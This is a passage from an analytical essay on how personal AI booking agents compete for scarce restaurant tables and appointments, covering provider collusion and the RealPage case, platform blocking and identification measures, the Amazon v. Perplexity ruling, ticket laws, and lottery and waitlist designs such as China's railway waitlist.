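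### When one company runs all the agents

A crowd of diners may still amount to only a few players if most of them use the same two or three providers. A provider whose customers include all 100 diners could draw ten names each week and send ten requests. It wouldn't have to persuade any agent to hold back, and numbering its customers would avoid the collisions that occur when copies of a model make the same choice. It could also keep a rota, since it would know who had already dined.

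Copies of one agent might even hold back without central control. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents may be able to read each other's code before they act, and cite a 2004 result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. Suppose each diner sends a program that makes one attempt if all the other programs are identical to it, and otherwise competes as hard as it can. If everyone sends this program, they all hold back. A diner who changes the program to cheat sets off the contest that same week, before gaining anything. Restraint then works even among people who meet only once, so δ no longer matters.

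In practice, a diner's agent cannot read the code of a stranger's agent, and two agents with the same code may have very different instructions from their owners. A provider could vouch for its own customers' agents, but not for those of other companies. If another company's agents keep making thousands of attempts, a provider that sends only ten requests will lose most of the tables, and its customers will have a reason to leave.

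Two large providers might find it easier to hold back than their customers would. If they shared the ten tables equally, each would win $250 worth for its customers. By the two-player formula, open competition would leave each with $125. Defecting would bring a provider nearly $500, but only once. They therefore need a δ of only 0.667 to keep holding back, and they would meet again the next day at thousands of restaurants. The law might not allow them to agree on limits, however.

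The same concentration makes harmful collusion easier. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "backdoor" to collusion, in which a company sells pricing agents that happen to keep prices high when they compete with each other. Shops might buy these agents because they earn more, without discussing prices with competitors. A provider of buying agents could likewise become popular because its agents rarely outbid one another.

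### Hubs, spokes and rents

Competition lawyers call coordination through a shared supplier a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The supplier is the hub and the competitors are the spokes. The competitors have no direct contact with each other, but the supplier passes information between them or tells them all what to do.

The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp explains in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* that when an agent acts as a hub, collecting prices and output from competing sellers, American law treats this as an exchange of information. Such exchanges can be illegal but often are not, because markets may work better when sellers know more. If the agent also gets each seller to commit to the price the agent recommends, the arrangement becomes a price-fixing conspiracy, even if the sellers never made a deal with each other.

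The best-known case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The United States sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies. Its "guardrails" overrode its normal calculations in ways that tended to push rents up. Landlords also discussed pricing at meetings that RealPage held for its users.

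Each landlord had signed a separate contract with RealPage. The government argued that the landlords had agreed to align their prices when they chose software they knew would align them. Its complaint quotes RealPage and the landlords as saying that a rising tide lifts all ships. North Carolina's attorney general said landlords used RealPage for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV.

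In May 2026, a judge approved the settlement that RealPage and the federal government had reached in November 2025 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage's software may no longer use confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents, apart from narrow exceptions. RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a current lease. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and a limit on how far rents can fall must apply equally to how far they can rise. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

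RealPage paid no damages to the federal government and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. Renters who had sued separately reached court-approved settlements with RealPage and landlords worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The defendants deny the allegations, and the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court did not decide who was right. The case therefore shows what regulators object to, but not how much the software raised rents or whether a court would have found it illegal. Several states are still pursuing their own claims.

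Regulators have since applied the idea to other products. The law firm Bristows reports that the Danish competition authority warned the maker of an AI accounting assistant in May 2026. The assistant compared its users' fees and, in one example, suggested that Copenhagen carpenters charging less than the local average raise theirs. In Britain, the CMA is investigating whether hotel chains shared sensitive information through a data analytics company they use, according to Pinsent Masons' *CMA examines agentic AI and algorithmic collusion*.

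An AI provider may also be liable under European Union law if it knowingly helps others to collude, for instance by ignoring complaints, even in a market where it doesn't compete itself, according to DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026). American settlements have begun to cover the choice of software. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the six property managers, would forbid the company to agree with competitors, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product.

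A personal agent's provider holds information much like RealPage's. It may know how many of its customers want a certain table and the most each would pay. If it used this information only to stop a hundred agents from refreshing the same page for a free reservation, the restaurant would lose nothing, since there would be no price to push down. But if the restaurant auctioned the table and the provider told 99 of the agents not to bid, the provider would be running a bidding ring.

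The diners would probably face less legal risk than the landlords did. According to the CMA, British law prohibits agreements between "undertakings", meaning businesses, and a person who books dinner for two is hardly a business. The provider is one, however, and the CMA warns that a company may be held responsible if it passes confidential information between competitors or uses one competitor's secrets to advise another.

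## How booking platforms respond: blocking, identification and law

A booking platform can act without waiting for agents or their providers to hold back, because every online attempt passes through its site. It can slow agents down, block them, punish their owners, admit only those it recognises or charge them for access. Companies tried all of these in 2026, sometimes several at once. Resy banned bots outright after agents swarmed its restaurants, Faisal reports, but it also takes bookings from people using ChatGPT.

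### Slowing agents down

A rate limit caps the number of requests a site accepts from an account or network address in a given period. If ten agents each check for a cancelled table 200 times an hour, the 4 Charles rate, and the platform then allows each account only 20 checks an hour, it answers a tenth as many requests and each owner's chance of getting the table stays the same. A free table then stays open for about 16 seconds on average before an agent finds it, which is too short a delay for a restaurant to notice.

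This works only if each owner has one account. Someone with ten accounts can go back to 200 checks an hour and, against nine rivals with one account each, would get the table about half the time.

Limiting each network address instead is harder to get around, but it can block unrelated people who share an address. Muse runs on Meta's computers, so many of its users may reach a site from the same address. If the site allows each address 60 checks an hour and every agent makes four, the first 15 users exhaust the limit and the site blocks everyone else at that address.

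Resellers have long known how to spread their requests across addresses. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied software to ticket brokers. As Goldman understands the rather murky facts, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through many addresses of its own so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them.

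### Telling agents from people

A site can also try to keep agents out altogether. The traditional way is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. Amazon has used it against several of OpenAI's bots, but the file isn't legally binding and a bot can ignore it, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out. To block a particular bot, a site also has to list its name in the file. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, reports that Meta's Muse had no name for Amazon to list, so Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead.

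Stricter sites look for machine-like behaviour, such as checking for openings at perfectly even intervals, or ask visitors to press a button to confirm they are human. These tests miss some agents and block some people. Suppose 10,000 people and 500 agents are waiting for ten tables at noon, and the platform's test catches 95% of the agents but also 2% of the people. It blocks 475 agents and 200 people. If the remaining 25 agents are faster than everyone else, they can still take all ten tables. People booking by hand are then no better off, although the platform has fewer requests to answer.

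Sites also block some agents by accident. Walmart is an official partner of Muse, yet users have reported that its site blocked their agents. 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026) suggests that the button is the cause, because the interruption can make an agent fail the check. Cloudflare, whose software protects many websites, changed its default settings for bots on 15 September, which may have accidentally blocked more agents, but it said it had no precise data to share. A report that a site blocked an agent is therefore weak evidence that the company intended to.

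An agent that can't use a website can telephone instead. Faisal describes British restaurateurs going back to the phone to escape booking bots. But an AI caller reached Dave Strauss of Bouchon Racine by phone, which is how he takes booking requests every day from 11 a.m. Kowalski (2026) writes in *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* that nobody has confirmed the caller was Muse. Meta allows up to 20 Muse calls a day, according to its help page. If each call takes three minutes, one user's agent can take up an hour of restaurant staff time daily.

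### Banning the customer

Bans affect the person who decides how hard an agent tries. In a statement on reservation fraud, Resy says its measures include closing "rogue accounts" and cancelling suspicious reservations. The statement is mostly about people who resell tables, but the customer Resy shut out in August seems to have wanted the table for himself.

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines adopted harsher terms that let it cancel any ticket an AI agent booked, without notice and even if the passenger supervised the purchase, according to *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots* (Tunguz, 2026). The retailer Williams-Sonoma had changed its terms a month earlier, KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reports. Its customers now need the company's written permission to let an agent use their accounts, and they are responsible for all activity on those accounts, authorised or not.

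The threat of a ban works best on customers whose accounts hold something valuable. A frequent flyer is unlikely to risk years of air miles to save ten minutes, but a diner who has used a booking platform twice can register again with another e-mail address.

Sites can also mistake an agent using its owner's password for someone who has stolen that password. Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, was trying out Instinct when more than 20 listings appeared on his eBay account in quick succession. eBay took this for a break-in, removed the listings, reset his password and locked the account, Gazetteer SF reports.

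eBay's policy is also hard for customers to follow. Its user agreement explicitly bans "buy-for-me agents", according to Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*. But eBay told reporters that it does not prohibit every outside shopping agent, only unauthorised uses such as bulk copying of its pages, and Payments Dive, a trade publication, describes its work on official connections for agents like OpenAI's. These positions fit together if an agent needs eBay's permission as well as its owner's.

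### Letting approved agents in

With an official channel, the platform knows which company is sending a request and can decide which tables to show and how often the company may ask. In ChatGPT, for example, a user can see available times at Resy's US restaurants, choose one and confirm the booking with Resy. OpenTable's ChatGPT integration started on 10 August 2026 and brought in 190,000 seated diners in September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenTable’s ChatGPT Integration Accounted for 190,000 Seated Covers in September* (2026). The chief executive of OpenTable's parent company called it one of OpenTable's fastest-growing channels, from a small base.

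These figures are good evidence that people will book dinner through an AI, but weaker evidence about personal agents, because the diner still picks the time and neither company describes ChatGPT watching all night for a cancellation. Someone who wants a table at 4 Charles on a fully booked Saturday gets little help from such a channel and still has a reason to send an unofficial agent.

Other companies differ in how much access they allow agents. According to The Verge's October report, which Slashdot quotes at length, JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Delta prevents agents from booking flights, though it told reporters it was studying the technology. Meta has signed up Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy as partners for Muse, and Shopify has opened its network of online shops to agents generally.

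Yelp admits only agents whose companies pay for its data licensing programme. According to 24matins, an agent without such an agreement will probably fail to book a table or join a waiting list there. Neely, a business adviser, calls this policy "a price list, not a principle" in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (2026).

A flat fee affects who can send agents more than how often the agents try. If a licence cost $1 million a year, Meta, with more than 10 million Muse users in North America, would pay less than ten cents per user, while a startup with 10,000 users would pay $100 per user. Unlike the 49-cent fee per attempt, the licence doesn't discourage repeated checking.

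### Proving whom an agent acts for

A platform that admits only some agents needs a way to recognise them, since any program can claim to be Muse. A digital signature solves this with a pair of numbers, one secret and one public. One classic method works as follows, with numbers far too small for real use:

1. The provider publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret.
2. Its software condenses a request, including the site's address and the time, into a number, say 4.
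3. It raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, and the agent sends it with the request.
4. The platform raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the request, so the signature is genuine.

Anyone can check a signature, but only someone who knows the secret 7 can sign. An impostor could work out the 7 in this example because 33 is easy to split into 3 × 11. Real keys of this type use numbers of about 600 digits, which nobody can practically split this way. The request also includes the time, so an impostor can't reuse an old signature later. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group called Web Bot Auth on signatures for automated visitors. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025.

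Signatures from a few providers could cover much of the traffic. Tunguz cites the security firm HUMAN, which recorded eight times as many requests from AI agents in October 2026 as in August. Muse made 59% of them and OpenAI's agents 30%, so signatures from two companies could identify nearly nine in ten of those requests. The count presumably leaves out agents that pass for people.

A signature from a provider such as Meta proves that the request came from that provider, but not that a particular customer asked for it. To confirm the customer's request, the platform can have the customer log in and approve a limited task, such as booking one table for two on Saturday. It then gives the agent a token, a long code that works only for that task and expires afterwards. If the agent sends the token with every request, the platform can count the agent's attempts against that customer without slowing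 down the provider's other customers.

Meta is working with Walmart, the payments company Stripe and several makers of customer-service software on an open standard for how agents and businesses communicate. According to 24matins, one aim is to distinguish agents that act for a user from malicious bots.

Providers also need something in return for identifying their agents, such as reliable access at a moderate rate. Perplexity, an AI company whose assistant shops on Amazon for its users, declined to send an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Williams-Sonoma requires automated tools to identify themselves but bars them from shopping without permission, so an unapproved agent that identifies itself loses a sale it might have made in disguise.

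### One person behind each account

Even perfect signatures don't stop an owner from opening ten accounts. Platforms commonly ask for a phone number or payment card, but people can have several of each. A stronger check is a proof of personhood, a credential that a person can obtain only once. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one. Some systems check a passport, and others scan the iris.

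A person can use the credential without revealing their name to the booking platform. Their phone can use it to calculate a code that is always the same on Resy but different on OpenTable. Resy can then refuse a second account with the same code. The two platforms can't compare codes to find out where someone has been eating. The phone also sends a mathematical proof that the code comes from a valid credential, without revealing which one.

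This protection depends on how carefully the issuer handles its records. An issuer that keeps iris scans creates a lifelong risk for their owners, who can't change their eyes after a leak. If platforms demand a legal name instead of a code, they can also record what each person tried to book and where. That is a lot of privacy to give up for a restaurant booking, and even more for an appointment at a specialist clinic.

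Such checks also exclude people. Around 800 million people worldwide have no official identity document, and others have no smartphone or can't use one easily. A restaurant can take their bookings by phone, as Strauss does. An office that hands out visa interviews or medical appointments would need an equally good alternative, because the people who need them may have nowhere else to go.

People can also rent out their credentials. If 100 people each have one entry in a lottery for ten tables worth $50 each, an entry is worth $5. A reseller could pay someone with no interest in the restaurant $3 to enter and expect to make $2. Proof of personhood therefore raises the cost of multiple accounts from almost nothing to a few dollars each, which should deter most diners but not necessarily a business.

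### Amazon and Perplexity

The main American court case about personal agents concerns shopping, but it affects booking sites too. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon after finding "strong evidence" that the company had broken both laws, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney relied on an earlier ruling against Power Ventures, a company that had kept accessing Facebook with users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended her order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

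On 4 August the appeals court overturned the order and sent the case back to the lower court. According to McCarthy, the judges reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that its user is the one who accesses Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and they applied the principle that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

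The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in the anti-hacking laws and only the facts before the court. A footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) discusses contract and tort claims as other options for retailers. The court also saw users as reaching Amazon through their own computers. Muse runs on Meta's computers, so another court might find that Meta, not the user, is accessing the site.

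A software industry association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the association's brief argues that the decision leaves it unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, and that the judges overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant. Goldman similarly expects courts to examine what providers do to help their users. A provider that relayed requests through many addresses, as RMG apparently did, might lose the protection Perplexity received.

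If the user is the one accessing the site, the user may also be the one breaking its terms. A platform would seldom find it worthwhile to sue a diner, though. At a tenth of a cent per request, an agent working at the 4 Charles rate costs the platform $4.80 a day, so a ban is the likelier penalty.

### Tickets and tables

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, a US federal law passed in 2016, prohibits getting around a technical measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order in which people may buy. It also prohibits selling tickets that the seller knows, or should know, were obtained this way. The law applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it covers Broadway shows and football matches but not restaurants.

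The main prohibition can apply even if no tickets are resold. A personal agent that buys two seats within the posted limit and waits its turn in the online queue should be safe. An agent that uses its owner's three accounts to exceed the limit, or gets around the queue, could break the law even if the owner's family uses all the tickets. The courts in Amazon's case disagreed about whether the owner or the provider was responsible, and the same question would arise here.

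The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the BOTS Act together with state attorneys general, brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after the law passed. The defendants, three New York ticket brokers, accepted penalties of over $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland reseller, alleging that it had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six per person. That averages fewer than six per account, so a per-account limit alone would not have prevented a purchase of that size.

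New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2024, forbids reservation services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. It was aimed mainly at sites like Appointment Trader. Resy campaigned for the act and has since supported similar proposals in California, Florida and Illinois.

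An agent that books a table for its user doesn't seem to do any of those things, however often it checks the page. The provider's position is less clear, because the law's definition of a reservation service includes websites and apps that arrange bookings at other people's restaurants. A company that advertised tables at a particular restaurant, or charged customers for each table its agents obtained, would come closer to promoting or selling reservations. In October 2026 Jackson was still asking whether AI booking apps are legal in New York.

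### Whom blocking protects

Platforms present blocking as protection for their customers and small businesses. Resy argues that bots and unauthorised resellers cause no-shows and late cancellations, which restaurants with thin profit margins can't easily absorb. Amazon maintains that website owners must be able to set terms for agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). Goldman accepts that companies need this power against hostile attacks, but expects them to claim more of it than they should.

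Critics suspect that companies are protecting their income. Perplexity called Amazon's lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competitor that undermines its advertising and upselling. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, similarly argues that an agent that goes straight to the right product doesn't look at the advertisements. Amazon took in $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025. At a profit margin of about 50%, that is $34.3 billion in profit, nearly all the operating profit of its business outside cloud computing.

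The 50% margin is an estimate, and the comparison with United is weaker. Tunguz compares about $8 billion of the airline's revenue from seat upgrades, baggage, credit cards and similar sources with its operating profit of $4.7 billion, but that revenue isn't all profit, because United has to spend money to provide some of these things. The figures do show a motive for blocking agents, though a company with that motive can also have a real security problem.

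Booking platforms have different incentives. OpenTable earns fees from restaurants, so it benefits when diners arrive through ChatGPT, which fits its willingness to take part. Resy belongs to American Express and advertises "exclusive access" to restaurants. That access would be worth less if agents could reliably win the most coveted tables, so Resy has a commercial reason to keep agents away from those tables, in addition to the complaints from its restaurants.

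Blocking also gives platforms power over which agents people can use. EFF, a digital rights group, defends automated access partly because it lets people compare prices across shops. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). Wu (2026), in a legal commentary, argues that courts should presume a user's agent is authorised. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the court's opinion, thought an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice".

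That concern is strongest where there is plenty to buy. If Amazon blocks an agent that would have found the same kettle for $10 less elsewhere, the customer loses $10 and nobody else gets a kettle as a result. But when Resy blocks an agent trying to book a table at 4 Charles, another diner gets the table. A platform could therefore admit agents freely on quiet nights and restrict them only when demand exceeds the number of tables. It would still have to decide who gets those tables, for instance by using a lottery instead of first come, first served.

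## Changing the rule: lotteries, waiting lists, prices and caps

Agents keep checking a booking page because each check slightly raises their owner's chance of getting a table. If extra attempts didn't change that chance, nobody would have a reason to make them, however easy they were. A booking platform can remove the advantage of extra attempts by changing how it chooses who gets a table, and it doesn't need to know which requests come from agents.

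In a batch lottery, the platform collects requests over a period, such as noon to one o'clock, counts one entry per person and then draws the winners at random. A request that arrives at 12:59 has the same chance as one that arrives a millisecond after noon, and sending it again doesn't improve the odds.

Suppose the 100 diners who want one of ten tables, each worth $50 to them, enter such a lottery. Each diner still has a 10% chance, worth $5, but needs to make only one request, at one cent. Their total spending falls from about $472 in the raffle, where every attempt counted as a ticket, to $1. They save as much as if they had all agreed to make one attempt each, but in a lottery nobody can gain by making more. An agent would still be useful for remembering to enter, but its speed wouldn't affect the chance of winning.

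False accounts would restart the race, because each one gives a diner another ticket in the lottery. If an extra account costs one cent, each diner would open about 450 of them, and the group would again spend about $450. An average of nearly half a table out of the ten would also go to waste, because the platform can't tell when two winning accounts belong to the same diner.

Platforms' existing identity checks don't have to be perfect to prevent this. If everyone else has one account, a second one raises a diner's chance from 10% to about 19%, which is worth $4.46. Diners will stick to one account if the expense and trouble of getting a second outweigh that gain. For a slot worth $500 to each person, the gain rises to $44.60, so requiring a phone number might be enough for restaurant bookings but not for cup final tickets.

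### A lottery for visa appointments

Economists proposed a batch lottery for public offices after the German Foreign Office asked them for help. Its consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai gave out free visa appointments online to whoever booked first, and resellers were charging up to $500 for one. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019) report in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* that resellers also sold appointments at prestigious Chinese hospitals for up to 50 times the official price, and that some sold free repair appointments at Apple stores.

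The consulates checked identity documents, but resellers got around this with software that booked every slot under made-up names as soon as it appeared. When a customer paid, the reseller cancelled a booking and instantly rebooked the same slot in the customer's name. Unsold slots became no-shows. The Foreign Office tried adding slots, handing some of the work to private firms and waiting before it released cancelled slots, but a program that checks the page all day still gets the slot first when it reappears.

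Under the proposed rule, the office collects applications for, say, a day and draws the winners in the evening. A cancelled slot goes into the next day's draw, so a reseller can no longer pass it to a customer. The customer's chance in that draw is the same with or without a reseller, so the customer has no reason to pay one.

Hakimov and colleagues stress that the rule has to both stop resellers from transferring slots and remove the advantage of speed. Resellers who couldn't transfer slots could still use their speed to book in a customer's real name, and a lottery without identity checks would let them flood the draw with invented applicants and sell whatever they won. Personal agents normally book in their owner's real name, so an identity check alone would not slow them down, and only the lottery would remove their advantage.

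To test the rule, the economists had 240 people play 40 rounds in groups of six. One member of each group was a reseller and the others wanted appointments, each worth 50 to 100 points. There were always four slots, but in half the rounds only three people wanted one. The reseller could pay 150 points to enter the market and then set a price. Under first come, first served, a reseller who entered could book all four slots before anyone else. The table shows the results after participants had some experience with each rule.

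| | First come, five people | Lottery, five people | First come, three people | Lottery, three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Resellers who entered** | 79% | 20.5% | 47% | 7.5% |
| **Resellers' average profit** | 23 points | −23 points | about −20 points | −10 points |
| **Appointment seekers' average gain** | 37 points | 69 points | 55 points | 74 points |
| **Usable slots filled** | about 90% | about 90% | 80–85% | about 95% |

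The profits include zeros for resellers who stayed out, and the seekers' gains in the five-person rounds are adjusted because only four people can win. Each group returned to first come, first served after its first lottery rounds, and the resellers came back too, so the rule probably caused most of the difference. Even when only three people wanted the four slots, nearly half the resellers entered because they could create a shortage by booking everything.

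The seekers gained more under the lottery mainly because they no longer paid resellers. Resale moved slots only slightly towards the people who valued them most. If the five people are ranked from one (highest value) to five, the best possible average rank of four winners is 2.5, and random allocation would average 3. When all four slots were used, the average was 2.88 under first come, first served and 3.01 under the lottery.

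A reseller can still disrupt a lottery without making money. If 900 invented applicants join 100 real ones, nine out of ten slots will go unused on average. In the five-person lottery rounds, 41% of the resellers who entered submitted ten or more applications, apparently to block the draw. Hakimov and colleagues suggest charging a small deposit for each application, refunded when the applicant turns up.

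Another proposal is to give extra lottery tickets to people who have waited longer. That would help someone who keeps losing, but it would also encourage people to enter draws long before they want a slot. An agent could enter draws for its owner every week with almost no effort.

### Prices, deposits and limits

Rules other than a lottery can also reduce escalation. Each one below encourages different behaviour and disadvantages different people.

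| Rule | What people have reason to do | Who tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Auction** | Bid what the slot is worth to them | People with little money |
| **Deposit, returned on arrival** | Book only what they expect to use | People who can't spare the money or who fall ill |
| **Cancellation fee** | Make up their minds before booking | People whose plans change |
| **Waiting list** | Join early, even without a definite need | Newcomers and people with a sudden need |
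| **Limit on applications** | Choose where to apply carefully | People who would take anything and need many chances |
| **Preference signals** | Reveal which slot they want most | People with several urgent wishes |

A price that only winners pay makes winning worth less, so people spend less on attempts. If a $50 table costs $5 to book, winning it is worth $45, and spending on attempts in the raffle falls by a tenth, from $472 to about $425. In an auction where all 100 diners value a table at $50, bidding pushes the price up to $50, and diners have no reason to make extra attempts. The restaurant receives $500 that the diners would have kept in a lottery. In Krishnan and Imas's simulated market, where people wanted different things, prices recovered most of the losses caused by the flood of messages.

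Deposits and cancellation fees prevent hoarding better than they prevent races, since a diner who fails to get a table pays nothing. In the earlier example, 50 diners each held a second table because having a choice was worth $10 to them. A $20 cancellation fee would stop this, if not turning up costs at least as much as cancelling. Resellers can pass such charges on to their customers. A reseller who fails to sell one booking in ten and loses a $25 deposit on it can recover the loss by charging only about $2.80 more for each of the other nine.

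Double Chicken Please, the New York bar that had trouble with resellers' bots, combined several of these measures. It introduced a booking fee of $2.50 per person, began checking IDs at the door and stopped guests from holding several reservations within a certain period. Its co-founder Faye Chen says in Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* that fraudulent bookings fell, but it is unclear which of the three measures worked. In Resy's 2024 data, bots and brokers had four times the no-show rate of other users, which suggests that restaurants have good reason to try such measures.

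A waiting list spares people from checking for cancellations, but it rewards those who join before they need anything. Hakimov and colleagues give the example of Stockholm, where the wait for a rented flat has reached 20 years and parents put newborn babies on the list.

Limiting each diner to four applications would let restaurants answer every message again, but it would hurt a visitor who has one free evening and would eat anywhere. Preference signals are a gentler limit, under which people may apply as often as they like but can mark only a few applications as especially important. Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let each economist on its job market send two such signals to employers.

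Suppose the 100 diners can enter a lottery for ten tables on each of four Saturdays, and each diner values a table at $100 on one Saturday and $20 on each of the others. With a 10% chance every week, a diner can expect to gain $16 over the month. If each diner can mark one entry as a priority, and their favourite dates are evenly spread, 25 priority entries compete for the ten tables each week. Each diner then has a 40% chance of a table on their favourite date, which raises the expected gain to $40, although the restaurant serves no more people.

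Under such rules, people have to state their preferences in advance, which can be tedious. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make it easier to collect preferences and verify identities, so that markets can use rules that were once impractical. For example, an agent with its owner's anniversary on file could mark the right Saturday as preferred without asking.

### What a queue used to reveal

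Waiting in line wastes time, but the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a tedious procedure can also direct a benefit to those who need it most, because others won't bother. Agents remove much of the tedium, so people with less need are less likely to be put off.

Suppose 20 of the 100 diners value a table at $100 and the other 80 value it at $20. To get one of ten tables, they must queue for an hour, which costs each of them $30 in time. The 20 keen diners queue, since a 50% chance of a table is worth $50 to them, and the others stay at home. If agents can queue for $1 each, all 100 diners join.

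| Rule | Who tries | Value of the ten tables to the winners | Used up in trying | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People queue for an hour** | 20 keen diners | $1,000 | $600 | $400 |
| **Agents queue for $1** | All 100 | $360 | $100 | $260 |
| **Batch lottery** | All 100 | $360 | $1 | $359 |
| **$30 price, with a draw if too many accept** | 20 keen diners | $1,000 | almost nothing | about $1,000 |

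The old queue does slightly better than the lottery here, despite the wasted hours, because it keeps mildly interested diners away. When agents compete for the tables, diners still waste money, but the tables go to people more or less at random. A lottery is also random, but it avoids most of the waste.

Whether a wasteful contest is worth having depends on how widely people's valuations of the slot vary. Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden in 2008, and Daniele Condorelli in 2012, worked out the conditions. If two diners want one table and their valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100, a lottery gives it to someone who values it at $50 on average. An all-pay auction gives it to the diner who values it more, at about $67 on average, but the two diners together spend about $33 on bidding, which leaves a net benefit of about $33.

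The result reverses if a few people care far more than the rest. Suppose ten diners value a table at $400 and 90 value it at $20. A lottery for ten tables then yields $580 of value on average. In an all-pay auction, each keen diner can beat the other 90 by spending just over $20 worth of effort, which leaves about $3,800 of value after subtracting that effort. The auction has this advantage only if owners who care more also spend more. Under a flat subscription, all owners may let their agents try as hard as the software allows.

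Of the four rules in the table, the $30 price looks best by a wide margin, but the dollar figures measure how much people would pay, which depends on what they can afford as well as on how much they want the reservation. Someone who badly wants to go but has $15 left until payday is counted as valuing it at no more than $15. Many people will accept that for a restaurant, but for an appointment with a specialist or at a consulate, it could mean that a rich person with a minor problem goes ahead of a poor person with a serious one. An office that can tell whose need is most urgent can ask for evidence instead of using a price or a lottery, though checking it takes staff time.

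### Train tickets in China

China's railway has faced this kind of competition on a much larger scale. Hundreds of millions of people travel home around the Spring Festival, and in 2018 nearly 60 online platforms offered software that grabbed tickets from the official booking site, according to China Daily's *New booking service to give ticket buyers edge over scalpers* (2018). The software refreshed the site constantly and usually beat people looking for returned tickets by hand.

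China Daily's *National train ticket site adds waitlist function* describes the official waiting list that the railway added in May 2019. When a train sells out, travellers can join the list by confirming their identity with a face scan and paying the maximum fare in advance. Returned tickets go to people on the list before they reach the page where software could grab them. The railway refunds those who get nothing and charges no extra fee for the service.

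The list has helped many travellers. Before the 2026 Spring Festival, the railway expected to fill more than 70% of waiting-list orders, according to Huanqiu's *面对面丨春运售票进入最繁忙阶段 记者探访12306售票监控中心* (2026). But the list did not eliminate ticket-grabbing software. Huanqiu's *春运火车票背后博弈* (2019) reports that nearly 60 apps were still selling ticket-grabbing services in December 2019, and that at least 60 of 100 students surveyed had used a paid or shared "acceleration pack". One student said that classmates blamed a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone used the packs because everyone else did, though they might all have got tickets without them.

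The official site still received more than 150 billion visits a day at its peak, compared with about 15 million tickets, or roughly 10,000 visits per ticket, according to Beijing Review's *Improved Online Ticketing System* (2020). Shan Xinghua, the booking system's chief engineer, said in a 2026 interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, republished by Huanqiu, that one traveller's request to an outside platform could turn into hundreds, thousands or even tens of thousands of visits.

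The railway still serves its waiting list in order of arrival, so people now race to join it when tickets go on sale. For one train from Xi'an to Shanghai in May 2026, 10,853 people asked for a seat along the whole route in the first minute of sales, and the train had 1,012 seats. Huanqiu's *火车票开售即售罄?* (2026) gives these figures and notes that people who join the list earlier generally wait less. A traveller whose agent joins within a second therefore has an advantage over someone who needs a minute to fill in the form.

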